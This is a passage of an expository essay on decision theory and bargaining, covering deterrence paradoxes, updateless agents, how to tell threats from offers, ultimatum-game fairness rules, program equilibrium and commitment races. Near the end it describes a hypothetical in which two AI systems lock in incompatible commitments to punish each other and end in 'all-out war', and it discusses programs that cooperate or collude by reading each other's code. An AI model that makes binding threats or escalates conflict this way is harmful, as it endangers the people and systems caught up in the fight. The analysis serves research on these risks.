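A proposer whose target can read intentions is in the same position. The proposer would get help worth $5,000 for intending to revive the target, but would gain nothing from actually reviving it.

Kavka had already found the difficulty in nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he imagines a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The intention would very likely work, but if it failed, retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. He also concludes that a rational and good leader can't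 form this intention, because she sees conclusive reasons against the act, and that she may therefore have a duty to corrupt herself, for example through reeducation that makes her want revenge. Kavka compares this with handing the missiles to vengeful officers or to a machine, except that the leader hands them to her own future self.

In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), David Lewis accepts that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfill it. He finds this consistent because forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts. Lewis adds that "the action that should be performed might cause the one that shouldn't". Kavka and Lewis both doubt that the case is common. Kavka expects bluffing will usually be good enough, and Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States actually practiced.

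Lewis's view implies that the proposer should form the intention to revive if it can, and then should not revive anyone. This is coherent, but it won't reassure the target, who has to hope that the proposer won't abandon the intention on later reflection. It also doesn't explain how a proposer that already knows it should not revive anyone could form the intention to do so.

Defenders of forward-looking choice can reply that the proposer's problem is that it can't bind itself, not that it reasons badly. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defend standard decision theory this way, using a case with no predictor and nobody to persuade. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is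 worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some large number of pieces, she would get almost all of the apple and stay in Eden.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues against excusing a theory's bad results on the grounds that they arise only for people who can't bind themselves. Gauthier would agree. In his view, being rational doesn't limit what someone can do the way a lack of strength or talent does, because a rational person is just someone who chooses among the available acts for good reasons. He thinks we have misunderstood what good reasons are if they reliably keep people out of deals that would benefit them.

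### Whether a rational intention makes the act rational

In 1984, Gauthier proposed that an intention is rational if forming it has the best expected results, and that an act is rational if it carries out a rational intention. On this view, the proposer should revive the target, because intending to do so won the target's help. Someone who has won Kavka's million should likewise drink the toxin, and a nation whose deterrent has failed should retaliate, even though that is pointless.

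Gauthier argued that people who accept a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers that the policy doesn't require the acts, because the intention is what deters and any retaliation is an unwelcome side effect. Levy reports a similar objection to drinking the toxin: the million was a reason to intend to drink, but drinking won't earn any of it.

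Parfit illustrates the point with a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realizes that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was clearly rational. But while drugged, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do no good, since the robber was already convinced. On Gauthier's view, they are rational because they come from a state that was useful to be in. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and most readers probably will too.

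His other main example, Your Fatal Threat, concerns the target of a threat. Two people on a desert island can each see what the other is disposed to do. One has become a threat-fulfiller and keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, which is sensible when the threat-fulfiller can see it. Then the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, the threat-ignorer should rationally keep the coconut and die.

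Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten*, he holds that when keeping a commitment isn't a person's best option from now on, she should keep it only if doing so still leaves her better off than if she had never made it. The proposer that promised revival passes this test, because it has $3,000 after reviving the target and would have had nothing without the promise. The proposer that threatened harm fails it, because punishing a refusal leaves it with −$2,000, and it would have had nothing without the threat. A rational proposer that knows it wouldn't carry out a threat can't sincerely make that threat. So rational people can give assurances, but apparently can't make threats that would be costly to carry out.

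Gauthier shows that the test also rules out some useful assurances. In a variant of the harvest story, a farmer who gets no help ends up with 5. If he gets help and returns it, he has an 80 percent chance of ending up with 8 and a 20 percent chance of ending up with 0, which averages 6.4. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word would leave him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without giving it, so he would break it. The neighbor gets 9 by not helping. Helping would yield 10 if the farmer were certain to help in return, but it averages only 8 if he does so only when he is lucky, so the neighbor doesn't help. This problem matters less in the revival example, because the target has so much to gain. Even if there were a one in ten chance that reviving it would prove ruinously expensive and the proposer would then back out, the target would still be glad to pay $1,000 for a nine in ten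 chance of revival.

Gauthier then allows some threats after all, by applying the test to policies. A company that retaliates against every competitor that cuts its prices may be better off overall than if it had no such policy, even if a particular retaliation loses money. Suppose a proposer threatens 100 people, and 90 give in. It gains $450,000 of help and spends $20,000 punishing the other ten. Each punishment is a loss, but the policy is worth having, so the proposer can rationally carry out the punishments. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose more if carried out than the policy could gain. If each punishment cost this proposer $1,000,000, a single refusal would wipe out all its gains. Punishing wouldn't be rational, so the proposer couldn't sincerely threaten to do it.

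Parfit thinks that a test of this kind still gives the wrong answer on the island. Suppose that being a threat-ignorer had once saved the man's life. He has then gained from the disposition over his life as a whole, so by this test it would still be rational for him to ignore the threat and die over a coconut. Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is useful to have it. That would save the man on the island, but it would also release people from their promises. Being trustworthy helps the proposer while the target is deciding whether to help. After the target has helped, the proposer would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to break its word.

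MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, raises a similar objection, which he calls the reversion problem. Gauthier evaluates intentions by how well they serve a person's desires, and those desires don't change when she makes a promise. Once she has received the help, an intention to default serves them best. Gauthier once replied to him that someone whose commitments lapse like this doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, since others would know her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but concludes that an advantageous way of deliberating has to change something deeper than intentions.

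### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh himself proposes that a rational agent revises its aims. Before making its promise, the proposer comes to value keeping it at more than $2,000. This change serves its original aims because it wins the target's help. When the time comes, the proposer most wants to revive the target, so keeping the promise doesn't go against its desires. It also has no reason to change back, because changing back would be a mistake by its new desires. In the nuclear case, a leader who wanted to minimize all harm comes to make an exception for the harm she would inflict by carrying out her threat, so she can sincerely intend to retaliate.

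It's easy to accept that taking a pill to acquire the right desire would be a rational way for the proposer to win the target's help. Kavka's leader does much the same when she corrupts herself. But MacIntosh goes further and claims that a fully rational agent wouldn't need the pill. Its desires would change automatically whenever the change would serve them, just as its beliefs change when it gets new evidence.

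The comparison with belief is questionable, because a reward for holding a belief isn't evidence that the belief is true. Parfit uses this distinction against Gauthier, noting that it might be useful to believe that certain acts are rational even if they aren't. MacIntosh can reply that basic desires are different, since he assumes Hume's view that nothing makes a basic desire correct or incorrect, which leaves usefulness as the only standard. Even so, people seem unable to acquire desires on demand. If they could, the toxin puzzle would be easy, because anyone offered the million would come to want to drink the toxin.

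In a footnote, Lewis anticipates the idea that forming an intention means giving oneself a desire to act on it. He says that if this desire doesn't fit with the person's other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies one desire but not her desires taken as a whole. How serious this is depends on the case. A proposer that has come to value its word gives up $2,000 by keeping its promise, and might easily fit that into the rest of its aims. A leader who has acquired an exception for retaliation destroys nearly everything else she cares about if she retaliates. MacIntosh's proposal brings back the apocalyptic threats that Gauthier ruled out. He defends this by pointing out that a nation that can't threaten may face near-certain attack, while one that can threaten will probably never have to retaliate.

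### What an updateless proposer would do

An updateless proposer doesn't need a new desire to keep its promise. If a target has helped, the proposer revives it, for the same reason that a follower of FDT pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. If the proposer's policy were to leave such targets dead, a target that could predict this would have kept its $1,000.

That reason depends on how well the target predicts. Let a be the chance that the target helps if the proposer's policy is to revive helpers, and b the chance that it helps if the policy is to leave them dead. The honest policy is worth a × $3,000 and the dishonest one is worth b × $5,000, so the proposer keeps its word only if

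a / b > 5 / 3.

If the target forecasts the proposer equally well under both policies and helps only when it expects to be revived, honesty pays the proposer more than dishonesty only when the target is right more than 62.5 percent of the time. If the target is instead trusting, and would help with 90 percent probability whatever the proposer's policy, the proposer can expect $2,700 from honesty and $4,500 from dishonesty. An updateless proposer with no reputation to protect would therefore accept the help and not revive the target.

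An updateless proposer's promise is therefore credible only to a target that would probably have detected a false one, not to a target that relies on the proposer's pleasant manner. When the proposer understands the target far better than the target understands the proposer, knowing that the proposer is updateless gives the target little reassurance, and the target should still ask for a contract or a record of past revivals.

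An updateless proposer may also carry out threats that have failed. Suppose its targets can tell whether it would punish a refusal, and a share s of them would give in if it would. With $5,000 of help at stake and a punishment that costs $2,000, a policy of punishing refusers is worth

s × $5,000 − (1 − s) × $2,000

for each person it threatens. That is positive when s is above about 29 percent. If more people than that would give in, the proposer punishes those who refuse, although by then it gains nothing from doing so.

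This is close to Gauthier's abandoned view, and it allows apocalyptic threats. Suppose the proposer will only ever make one threat, which has a 99.9 percent chance of working and would cost $1,000,000 to carry out. Making the threat and standing by it is worth almost $4,000 on average, so an updateless proposer makes the threat and, if it fails, ruins itself by carrying it out. Gauthier came to reject this view because the agent persists in a plan after learning that the plan has led to disaster. A defender of updateless choice would answer, as Demski does about the bomb, that the proposer took this outcome into account when it chose the policy and has only learned that it lost a good bet.

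The share of targets who would give in isn't fixed, though. If enough targets have a policy of refusing, s falls below 29 percent, and the proposer does better to threaten nobody, even if it can't tell who would refuse. So an updateless proposer's threats depend on its targets' policies, and a target that knows this has a reason to consider how the proposer will respond when choosing its policy.

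## Telling a threat from an offer, and which demands to refuse

A target that refuses every demand gives up a $1,000,000 revival to save $1,000, while one that agrees whenever agreeing beats refusing gets the revival but also attracts blackmailers. The natural compromise is to accept offers and refuse threats, which requires a way to tell them apart.

The target can't tell a threat from an offer just by looking at what it stands to gain or lose from now on. Suppose a man dies in a fall, and a stranger who had nothing to do with it offers to revive him in return for help. Elsewhere, a killer murders a woman so that he can make her the same proposal. An executor decides for each of the dead exactly as that person would have. As before, helping costs the target $1,000, the help is worth $5,000 to the proposer, and a revival costs the proposer $2,000. The murder also cost the killer $600.

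| | Man who fell | Woman who was murdered |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer never came along | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| The executor agrees | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| The executor refuses | $0 | $0 |

Once both people are dead, their executors face identical choices. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes more generally that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since a deal leaves both parties better off than the worst case. Extortion and trade differ in the baseline, which here is what each person would have had if the proposer had never come along. Relative to that baseline, the man gains $999,000 by agreeing, while the woman loses $1,000 by agreeing and $1,000,000 by refusing.

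Under CDT and EDT, it doesn't matter now that she could have been alive, so both executors agree to help. It matters under FDT because a killer who foresaw a refusal would have had no reason to murder her. If the killer predicts well enough to meet the false alarm rule, her executor should refuse.

### Nozick's baseline

In 1969, the year he published Newcomb's problem, Nozick published the essay "Coercion", which most later philosophers of the subject have started from. It compares a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Every conditional proposal describes what will happen if the target complies and what will happen if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion classifies the proposal by whichever outcome the target likes less. If that outcome is worse for the target than the baseline, the proposal is a threat, and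 otherwise it is an offer.

A robber who will hurt anyone who keeps their wallet is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt. A travel agent is making an offer, since people don't normally get vacations without paying for them. The wording doesn't matter, because a robber and a company selling a lifesaving drug could both say "your money or your life".

People who die in falls normally stay dead, so the stranger is making an offer. Whether the killer is making a threat or an offer depends on when the comparison starts. Before the murder, the woman could expect to live, so his scheme as a whole makes her worse off. After it, she could expect to stay dead, so he seems to be making an offer too.

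Nozick saw a similar difficulty in his example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason, then says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes two baselines. The owner's proposal is an offer compared with the statistical baseline, which is what usually happens, but a threat compared with the moral baseline, which is what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him. The killer is likewise threatening the woman, because he surely ought to undo the murder if he can, and she would prefer that.

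Sometimes the target prefers the statistical baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20 but now also wants him to do something disagreeable. We can suppose that the dealer morally shouldn't sell drugs at all. But the addict would prefer the usual arrangement, so Nozick counts the new terms as a threat.

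This solution can give the wrong answer in the stranger's case. Many people think that someone who sees a child drowning has to help, without first asking for $1,000. If the stranger has a similar duty to revive the man, then the moral baseline is that the man lives, which he would prefer to the stranger's proposal. That makes the proposal a threat, so a man whose policy is to refuse threats would turn it down and stay dead.

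According to a course handout, *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the statistical baseline is unstable. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than usual, but he is only making a worse offer.

Other philosophers have proposed different baselines. Michael Gorr lets the target's preferences decide every case, but then a power company would be threatening its customers whenever it asked them to pay, because they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer asks whether refusing would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposer would violate its rights. David Zimmerman asks how well off the target would be without the proposer's interference. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman's baseline is useful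 here because it lets us condemn the killer's proposal no matter when the comparison starts. It also lets us condemn a stranger who hid the man's body from a hospital that would have revived him for free.

These philosophers mainly want to know when pressure makes consent invalid or excuses wrongdoing, rather than which demands to refuse. For Wertheimer, a threat is coercive only if it leaves the victim no reasonable choice but to give in. In Kiener's example, someone who damages a car because she will otherwise lose an arm has a good excuse because it was reasonable to comply. So a target can know that a demand is coercive without knowing that it should refuse.

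### What the proposer would otherwise have done

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss FDT, have suggested tests that don't depend on anyone's rights. Under one, which we can call the ignored-demand test, the proposer is making a threat if it wouldn't do the harmful thing to a target that it knew ignored all demands.

The stranger is making an offer, because he wouldn't revive a man who ignored all demands. Reviving him would cost $2,000 and bring in nothing. The killer is making a threat, because he wouldn't have murdered a woman who ignored all demands, since he would have spent $600 for nothing.

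The test depends on the proposer's motives as well as its acts. A kind stranger who would have revived the man anyway, but asks for help in case he can get some, is making a threat, because the man does better if the stranger expects him to refuse. A killer who murdered the woman out of hatred, and only later thought of selling her life back to her, would have killed her whatever her policy was. By the ignored-demand test, he is making an offer. Her executor should accept it, however outrageous it is, because a policy of refusing wouldn't have saved her. Nozick would presumably still call it a threat, since the killer owes her a revival. He may be right, but the executor may still be right to pay.

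Under another suggestion, the cost test, a proposal is a threat if carrying out the harm would leave the proposer worse off than if he had never begun. If the man's executor refuses, the stranger ends up with $0, just as if he had never asked, so he is making an offer. If the woman's executor refuses, the killer has lost $600, so he is making a threat. But the killer who acted out of hatred thinks his $600 was well spent, so his threat passes as an offer under this test too.

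We should narrow the cost test slightly, so that it counts only what the proposer loses by making the target worse off. If the stranger had spent $500 on travel, a refusal would leave him $500 poorer, but that loss would not turn his offer into extortion. The narrower test also handles mortgages sensibly. A lender that repossesses a house recovers some of its money, so it gains by acting on its warning, and a borrower who ignored the warning as a mere threat would lose the house.

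Both tests are quick ways to check whether the target does better when others expect it to pay or to refuse. For example, being expected to pay helps people when it leads strangers to revive them after accidents, but hurts them when it leads killers to murder them.

This comparison sometimes requires looking beyond one proposer's motives. Suppose a photographer accidentally catches an adulterous couple in a street scene and asks for money to suppress the picture. If he would have taken and published it anyway, he passes the ignored-demand test. But if couples usually pay, photographers who happen to work where couples meet will earn more, and the others may have to change jobs. Couples' willingness to pay therefore leads to more such photographs, even if no photographer ever sets out to blackmail anyone.

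Proposers can also lie about what they would otherwise have done. An extortionist benefits if his victims believe that he would have harmed them anyway, so the killer has a reason to claim that he kills for pleasure. He might even change himself so that he does enjoy killing. If he did this because he expected people to pay, a policy of refusing could still have deterred him, but the executor may have no way to find out why he changed.

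### Taxes and legal penalties

Suppose a citizen owes $10,000 in tax and would give $200,000 to avoid going to prison for not paying it. Under the ignored-demand test, whether the state is threatening her depends on whether the test is applied to all citizens or to her alone. If the state knew that nobody responded to punishment, it would have little reason to spend money on jailing tax evaders, so by this test it is threatening its citizens as a group. If it knew that only this one citizen ignored all demands, it would probably still jail her as an example to the rest, so by this test it isn't threatening her in particular. The cost test has the same ambiguity, because the state loses money by jailing her but protects the revenue it gets from everyone else.

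Her own decision is easier. The state bills everybody without first predicting who will refuse. Under the false alarm rule, she should refuse only if a policy of refusing would leave her with less than a 5 percent chance of prison, and it clearly wouldn't. If taxes pay for roads and courts worth more to her than $10,000, she may not even want to deter the demand. A large group that could coordinate a tax strike might reasonably decide differently.

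Philosophers disagree about whether legitimate threats are coercive. Kiener's example is a police officer who orders someone to drop a gun or be shot. The gunman can decide what to do without knowing whether the threat is coercive. An officer who knew that the gunman ignored all orders would probably shoot sooner, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't protect the gunman.

### Dividing a gain

A target that has identified an offer still has to decide what price to accept. Suppose the stranger wants cash for the revival, which costs him $2,000 and is worth $1,000,000 to the man. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. If the man's policy is to accept every such offer, a stranger who knows this can charge $999,999. But refusing to deal at all would lose a joint gain of $998,000.

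Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If she rejects it, both get nothing. *Ultimatum game*, a reference article, compares this to a sale between the owner of the only used car in town and the only buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the owner and $8,000 to the buyer. If the buyer stubbornly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the owner has to accept a tenth of the $3,000 gain or get none of it.

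A responder who follows CDT or EDT accepts $1, just as she would pay a blackmailer whose letter had arrived. An updateless responder can do much better against a proposer who follows either theory and can predict her. If her policy is to reject anything below $9, he offers her $9. But an updateless proposer might adopt an equally stubborn policy, and *Ultimatum game* does not formally derive what two such players should do.

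It does describe an informal rule that Yudkowsky proposed. The responder starts with a view about what is fair, say $5 each, and accepts any offer at least that good. If she always accepted less, proposers would offer her less. But if she always rejected less, then she and a proposer who honestly thought that $4.99 was her fair share would both get nothing. So she sometimes accepts a low offer, but not often enough for the proposer to gain by making it. If he would keep k dollars, where k is more than 5, she accepts with a probability just under

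5 / k.

If he demands $6, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, or about 83 percent. He then averages a little less than $5, and she averages about $3.33. For larger demands, she lowers the probability enough that he averages less the more he demands.

The table compares this with the acceptance rates of human responders in an experiment that the article cites.

| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average under the rule | People's acceptance rate | Proposer's average against people |
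|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | $6 | Just under 83% | Just under $5 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | $7 | Just under 71% | Just under $5 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | $8 | Just under 63% | Just under $5 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | $9 | Just under 56% | Just under $5 | 20% | $1.80 |

People reject very low offers much more often than the rule requires. This may be sensible if some responders are more lenient than others. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70 percent probability, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, but a few accept it with 90 percent probability, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient, he does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering everyone $5. The other responders then have to reject $3 more often to make $5 the better offer.

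Yudkowsky's original example, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), has two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One program proposes a deal that would give it 14 points and the other 9. He argues that the other should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because accepting would reward programs for proposing such deals. But it could accept a deal that gave it 10 points and its opponent 11, since the opponent would still have done better with the fair result of 12. This example doesn't involve chance, but in the ultimatum game, where the responder can't propose a different split, rejecting some offers at random achieves the same thing on average.

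The method also works against threats, as long as the target knows what the threat cost. The killer has already spent $600 on the murder and gains $3,000, after paying for the revival, if the executor agrees to help, so he profits on average only if executors agree more than 20 percent of the time. An executor whose policy is to agree slightly less often than that gives him no reason to kill, and still leaves the woman nearly a one in five chance of revival if he kills her anyway. An executor who doesn't know what the murder cost should refuse.

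### Disagreement, waste and commitment

The rule doesn't determine what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness and asks how to act on it. In the ultimatum game, equal shares are an obvious choice, and the Shapley value, a standard formula that pays each party according to what it adds to the group on average, gives the same result. The fair price of a revival is much less obvious. The stranger might think that he and the man should split the $998,000 gain equally, which means a price of $501,000 and a profit of $499,000. The man might think that a rescuer deserves his costs and a decent fee, say $10,000 in all, for a profit of $8,000. If the stranger asks for $501,000, the man accepts under the rule with a probability of just under 8/499, or about 1.6 percent, so he almost certainly stays dead even though both of them may be sincere about what is fair.

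DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), sees no strong reason to expect even advanced AI systems to converge on the same fair demands. He considers existing proposals for handling incompatible demands promising but says they have problems with incentives and credibility. Defenders of the rule can reply that it at least gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, because a responder who claims $7 is her fair share will lose more deals without getting better offers from a proposer who follows the same rule.

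Even a small disagreement can lose the players the whole $10, which happens about one time in six when the proposer offers $4. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggests a less wasteful arrangement, in which each player gets what the other considers fair. If the proposer thinks it fair to keep $6 and give the responder $4, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair, then he gets $5, she gets $4, and they lose only $1. Another commenter objects that each player's view of fairness then affects only the other's payoff. A slightly spiteful player could cut the other's share without losing anything himself, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule he would lose something too. Some waste seems hard to avoid. *Ultimatum game* reports an earlier proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both leave no gains unclaimed and give the parties no incentive to lie about what they want.

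The responder's policy may itself look like a threat. If she knew that the proposer ignored all demands, she would take his $4, so by the ignored-demand test she is threatening him when she says she might reject it. By the same test, he is threatening her too if he would have offered $5 to someone he knew would never take less. By the cost test, neither is making a threat, because a rejection leaves both of them no worse off than when they started. The tests can distinguish the killer from the stranger, but they help little in deciding how much the stranger may charge.

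The responder also has to carry out her rejections. Once she has drawn a random number for which her policy is to reject $4, doing so only costs her $4, so a follower of CDT would take the money. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the manager of a risk analytics team describes trying something similar before a performance review. He told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but that the probability would be 90 percent if he got an average rating and 50 percent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll, and the story gives no evidence that the announcement affected the rating.

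A commenter on his account objects that the proposer may say he had already fixed his offer at $2 before hearing the responder's policy. Under the rule, she should still treat this like any other offer of $2 and reject it a little more than 37 percent of the time. This risk deters him only if he expected it when he fixed his offer.

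## What happens when both sides can predict and commit

In most of the cases so far, one side predicts and the other responds. If each side can predict the other and fix its policy in advance, as the proposer and responder in the ultimatum game may both try to do, it is much less clear who should give way.

### Two policies that don't bend

Suppose again that a proposer wants help worth $5,000, which would cost the target $1,000, and that it can spend $2,000 to do the target $50,000 of harm. The proposer could threaten every target and punish those who refuse, or it could predict each target's response and threaten only those who would give in. The target could refuse every threat, or it could give in only to proposers that it predicts will threaten it whether or not it would give in.

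| | Target always refuses | Target gives in to those who threaten regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer threatens regardless | Proposer −$2,000, target −$50,000 | Proposer $5,000, target −$1,000 |
| Proposer threatens only if it pays | $0 each | $0 each |

In the bottom-right cell, the proposer makes no threat because it predicts that this target gives in only to the other kind of proposer.

If the proposer knows that the target will always refuse, it does better to threaten only when it would profit from doing so, since it then loses nothing instead of $2,000. If the target knows that the proposer will threaten regardless, it does better to give in and lose $1,000 instead of $50,000. Each side therefore wants the other to learn that it won't change its policy. But if neither side changes its policy, both get their worst result. The game of Chicken, in which two people drive straight at each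 other and each hopes the other will swerve, works much the same way.

If the two sides have to choose before they know each other's policies, their choices depend on what they believe. Suppose the proposer sees a 40 percent chance that the target will give in. Making the threat regardless of the target's policy is then worth 0.4 × $5,000 − 0.6 × $2,000, or $800, so the proposer makes it. Suppose the target thinks that 60 percent of proposers would threaten it regardless if its policy were to give in, but only 1 percent would if it always refused. Giving in would cost it $600 on average and refusing would cost it $500, so it refuses. Neither has miscalculated, but the target has badly misjudged this proposer. The proposer loses $2,000 and the target loses $50,000.

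### Programs that read each other

Misjudgments like this can't happen if each side can read the other's policy. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a model in which players submit computer programs that act for them. As *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains, each program takes the other's source code as input and returns an action. The programs are in "program equilibrium" if neither player could improve its payoff by changing only its own program.

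In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the ordinary game, a player always does better by defecting. But if both players submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against any other program, each gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

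This works even though the players meet only once and care only about their own payoffs. It also works for followers of CDT, because a player's choice of program causes the other program to cooperate or defect. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, though, because if one player's program always defects, the other can't do better than to defect too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any pair of definite actions that is stable in the original game stays stable when players submit programs. Requiring an exact copy is also fragile, since two programs with the same purpose would defect against each other if they differed only in a variable's name.

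Readable programs would solve the proposer's credibility problem in the revival example without a contract or a reputation. The target can submit a program that helps only if the proposer's program revives those who help. A proposer that planned to accept the help and leave the target dead would then get nothing, so it does better to submit an honest program and end up with $3,000. But the target can just as easily read a program that punishes every refusal, so threats become credible too.

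Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices could satisfy both advertisements. They avoid this problem by letting a commitment depend on the other side's commitment, but not on the other side's final action.

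They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive toward everyone else. If the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma and the lawyers' fees are negligible, neither spouse can lose by hiring a flexible lawyer, whatever the other does. If both hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

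### Why conditional commitments don't settle the terms

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious outcome for the players to aim at, but most bargaining doesn't. Kalai and colleagues prove in their "commitment folk theorem" that conditional commitments can support any outcome of a two-player game, or any lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least the payoff it could still get if the other tried to make that payoff as low as possible.

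In this construction, each player submits a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposed lotteries match, a rule adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the result to draw the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither player can rig the draw as long as the other picks its number at random. If the lotteries differ, each player takes its fallback action, chosen to hold the other to its minimum payoff.

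Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. If both enter, each earns 1. If only one enters, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. Without commitments, both enter. With commitments, they can in effect toss a coin to decide which one enters, and average 5 each. (Tennenholtz's programs do less well here because they randomize independently. The highest equal average they can reach is about 2.8, when each firm enters with probability 5/9.) But averages of 9 for one firm and 1 for the other are equally stable, and so is every split in between.

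The same goes for what the stranger charges to revive the man who fell. Prices of $3,000 and $999,000 can both be stable. In each case, both programs accept only that price, so neither party can gain by changing only its own program. Threats widen the range further. A proposer that can do $50,000 of harm can lower the target's minimum to −$50,000, so in some stable outcomes the target gives up nearly that much to avoid the harm. In another stable outcome, the proposer leaves the target alone.

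The parties could try to agree on one of these outcomes, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that this may require them to agree on what would happen otherwise. For example, two players in a game of Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but both will refuse if each is confident that the other is about to swerve anyway.

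### The race to commit first

One way to get the outcome you want is to commit to it before the other side commits to anything. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger in this when agents choose entirely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether their present options result from someone's malice. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they yield to credible threats themselves. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

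Which agent commits "first" depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, rather than on clock time. An agent has to adapt to any commitment it has learned about before it chooses, so if it keeps investigating its opponent, it may discover a commitment it would rather not have known about. Agents therefore have a reason to commit while they know little, although they would all make better commitments if they waited. If they commit without knowing each other's commitments, they may lock in an outcome that is disastrous for everyone.

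DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes a case in which two parties each bind themselves to demand 60 percent of something and can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. By the time they find out, they have locked in demands that add up to 120 percent. Each could have tried to avoid this by committing to 60 percent unless the other had made an incompatible commitment. But an opponent who knew about that exception could exploit it by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

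Trying to be fair doesn't necessarily help. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards for dividing gains, and they can differ a lot. Suppose two parties are dividing $100,000, but one of them can't use more than $60,000. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each party gets $50,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could have got, so the party with no limit gets $62,500 and the other gets $37,500. If each party sincerely holds the standard that favors it, their demands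 add up to $112,500.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that agents clever enough to bind themselves would foresee this. He replies that the incentive to commit early may lead them to do so before they are clever enough. To the objection that people rarely end up in such fights, he replies that this is partly because people usually care about their reputations and can't easily bind themselves. For example, a friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't commit to it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

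### Whether updateless choice ends the race

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that being updateless probably won't be enough to keep agents out of commitment races, though some people expect it to be because updateless agents don't need to bind themselves. An updateless agent's policy depends on its prior, meaning its beliefs before the evidence comes in. If it initially believes that most opponents will back down, its best policy may be to stand firm whatever happens, and two agents with priors like that will end up in conflict.

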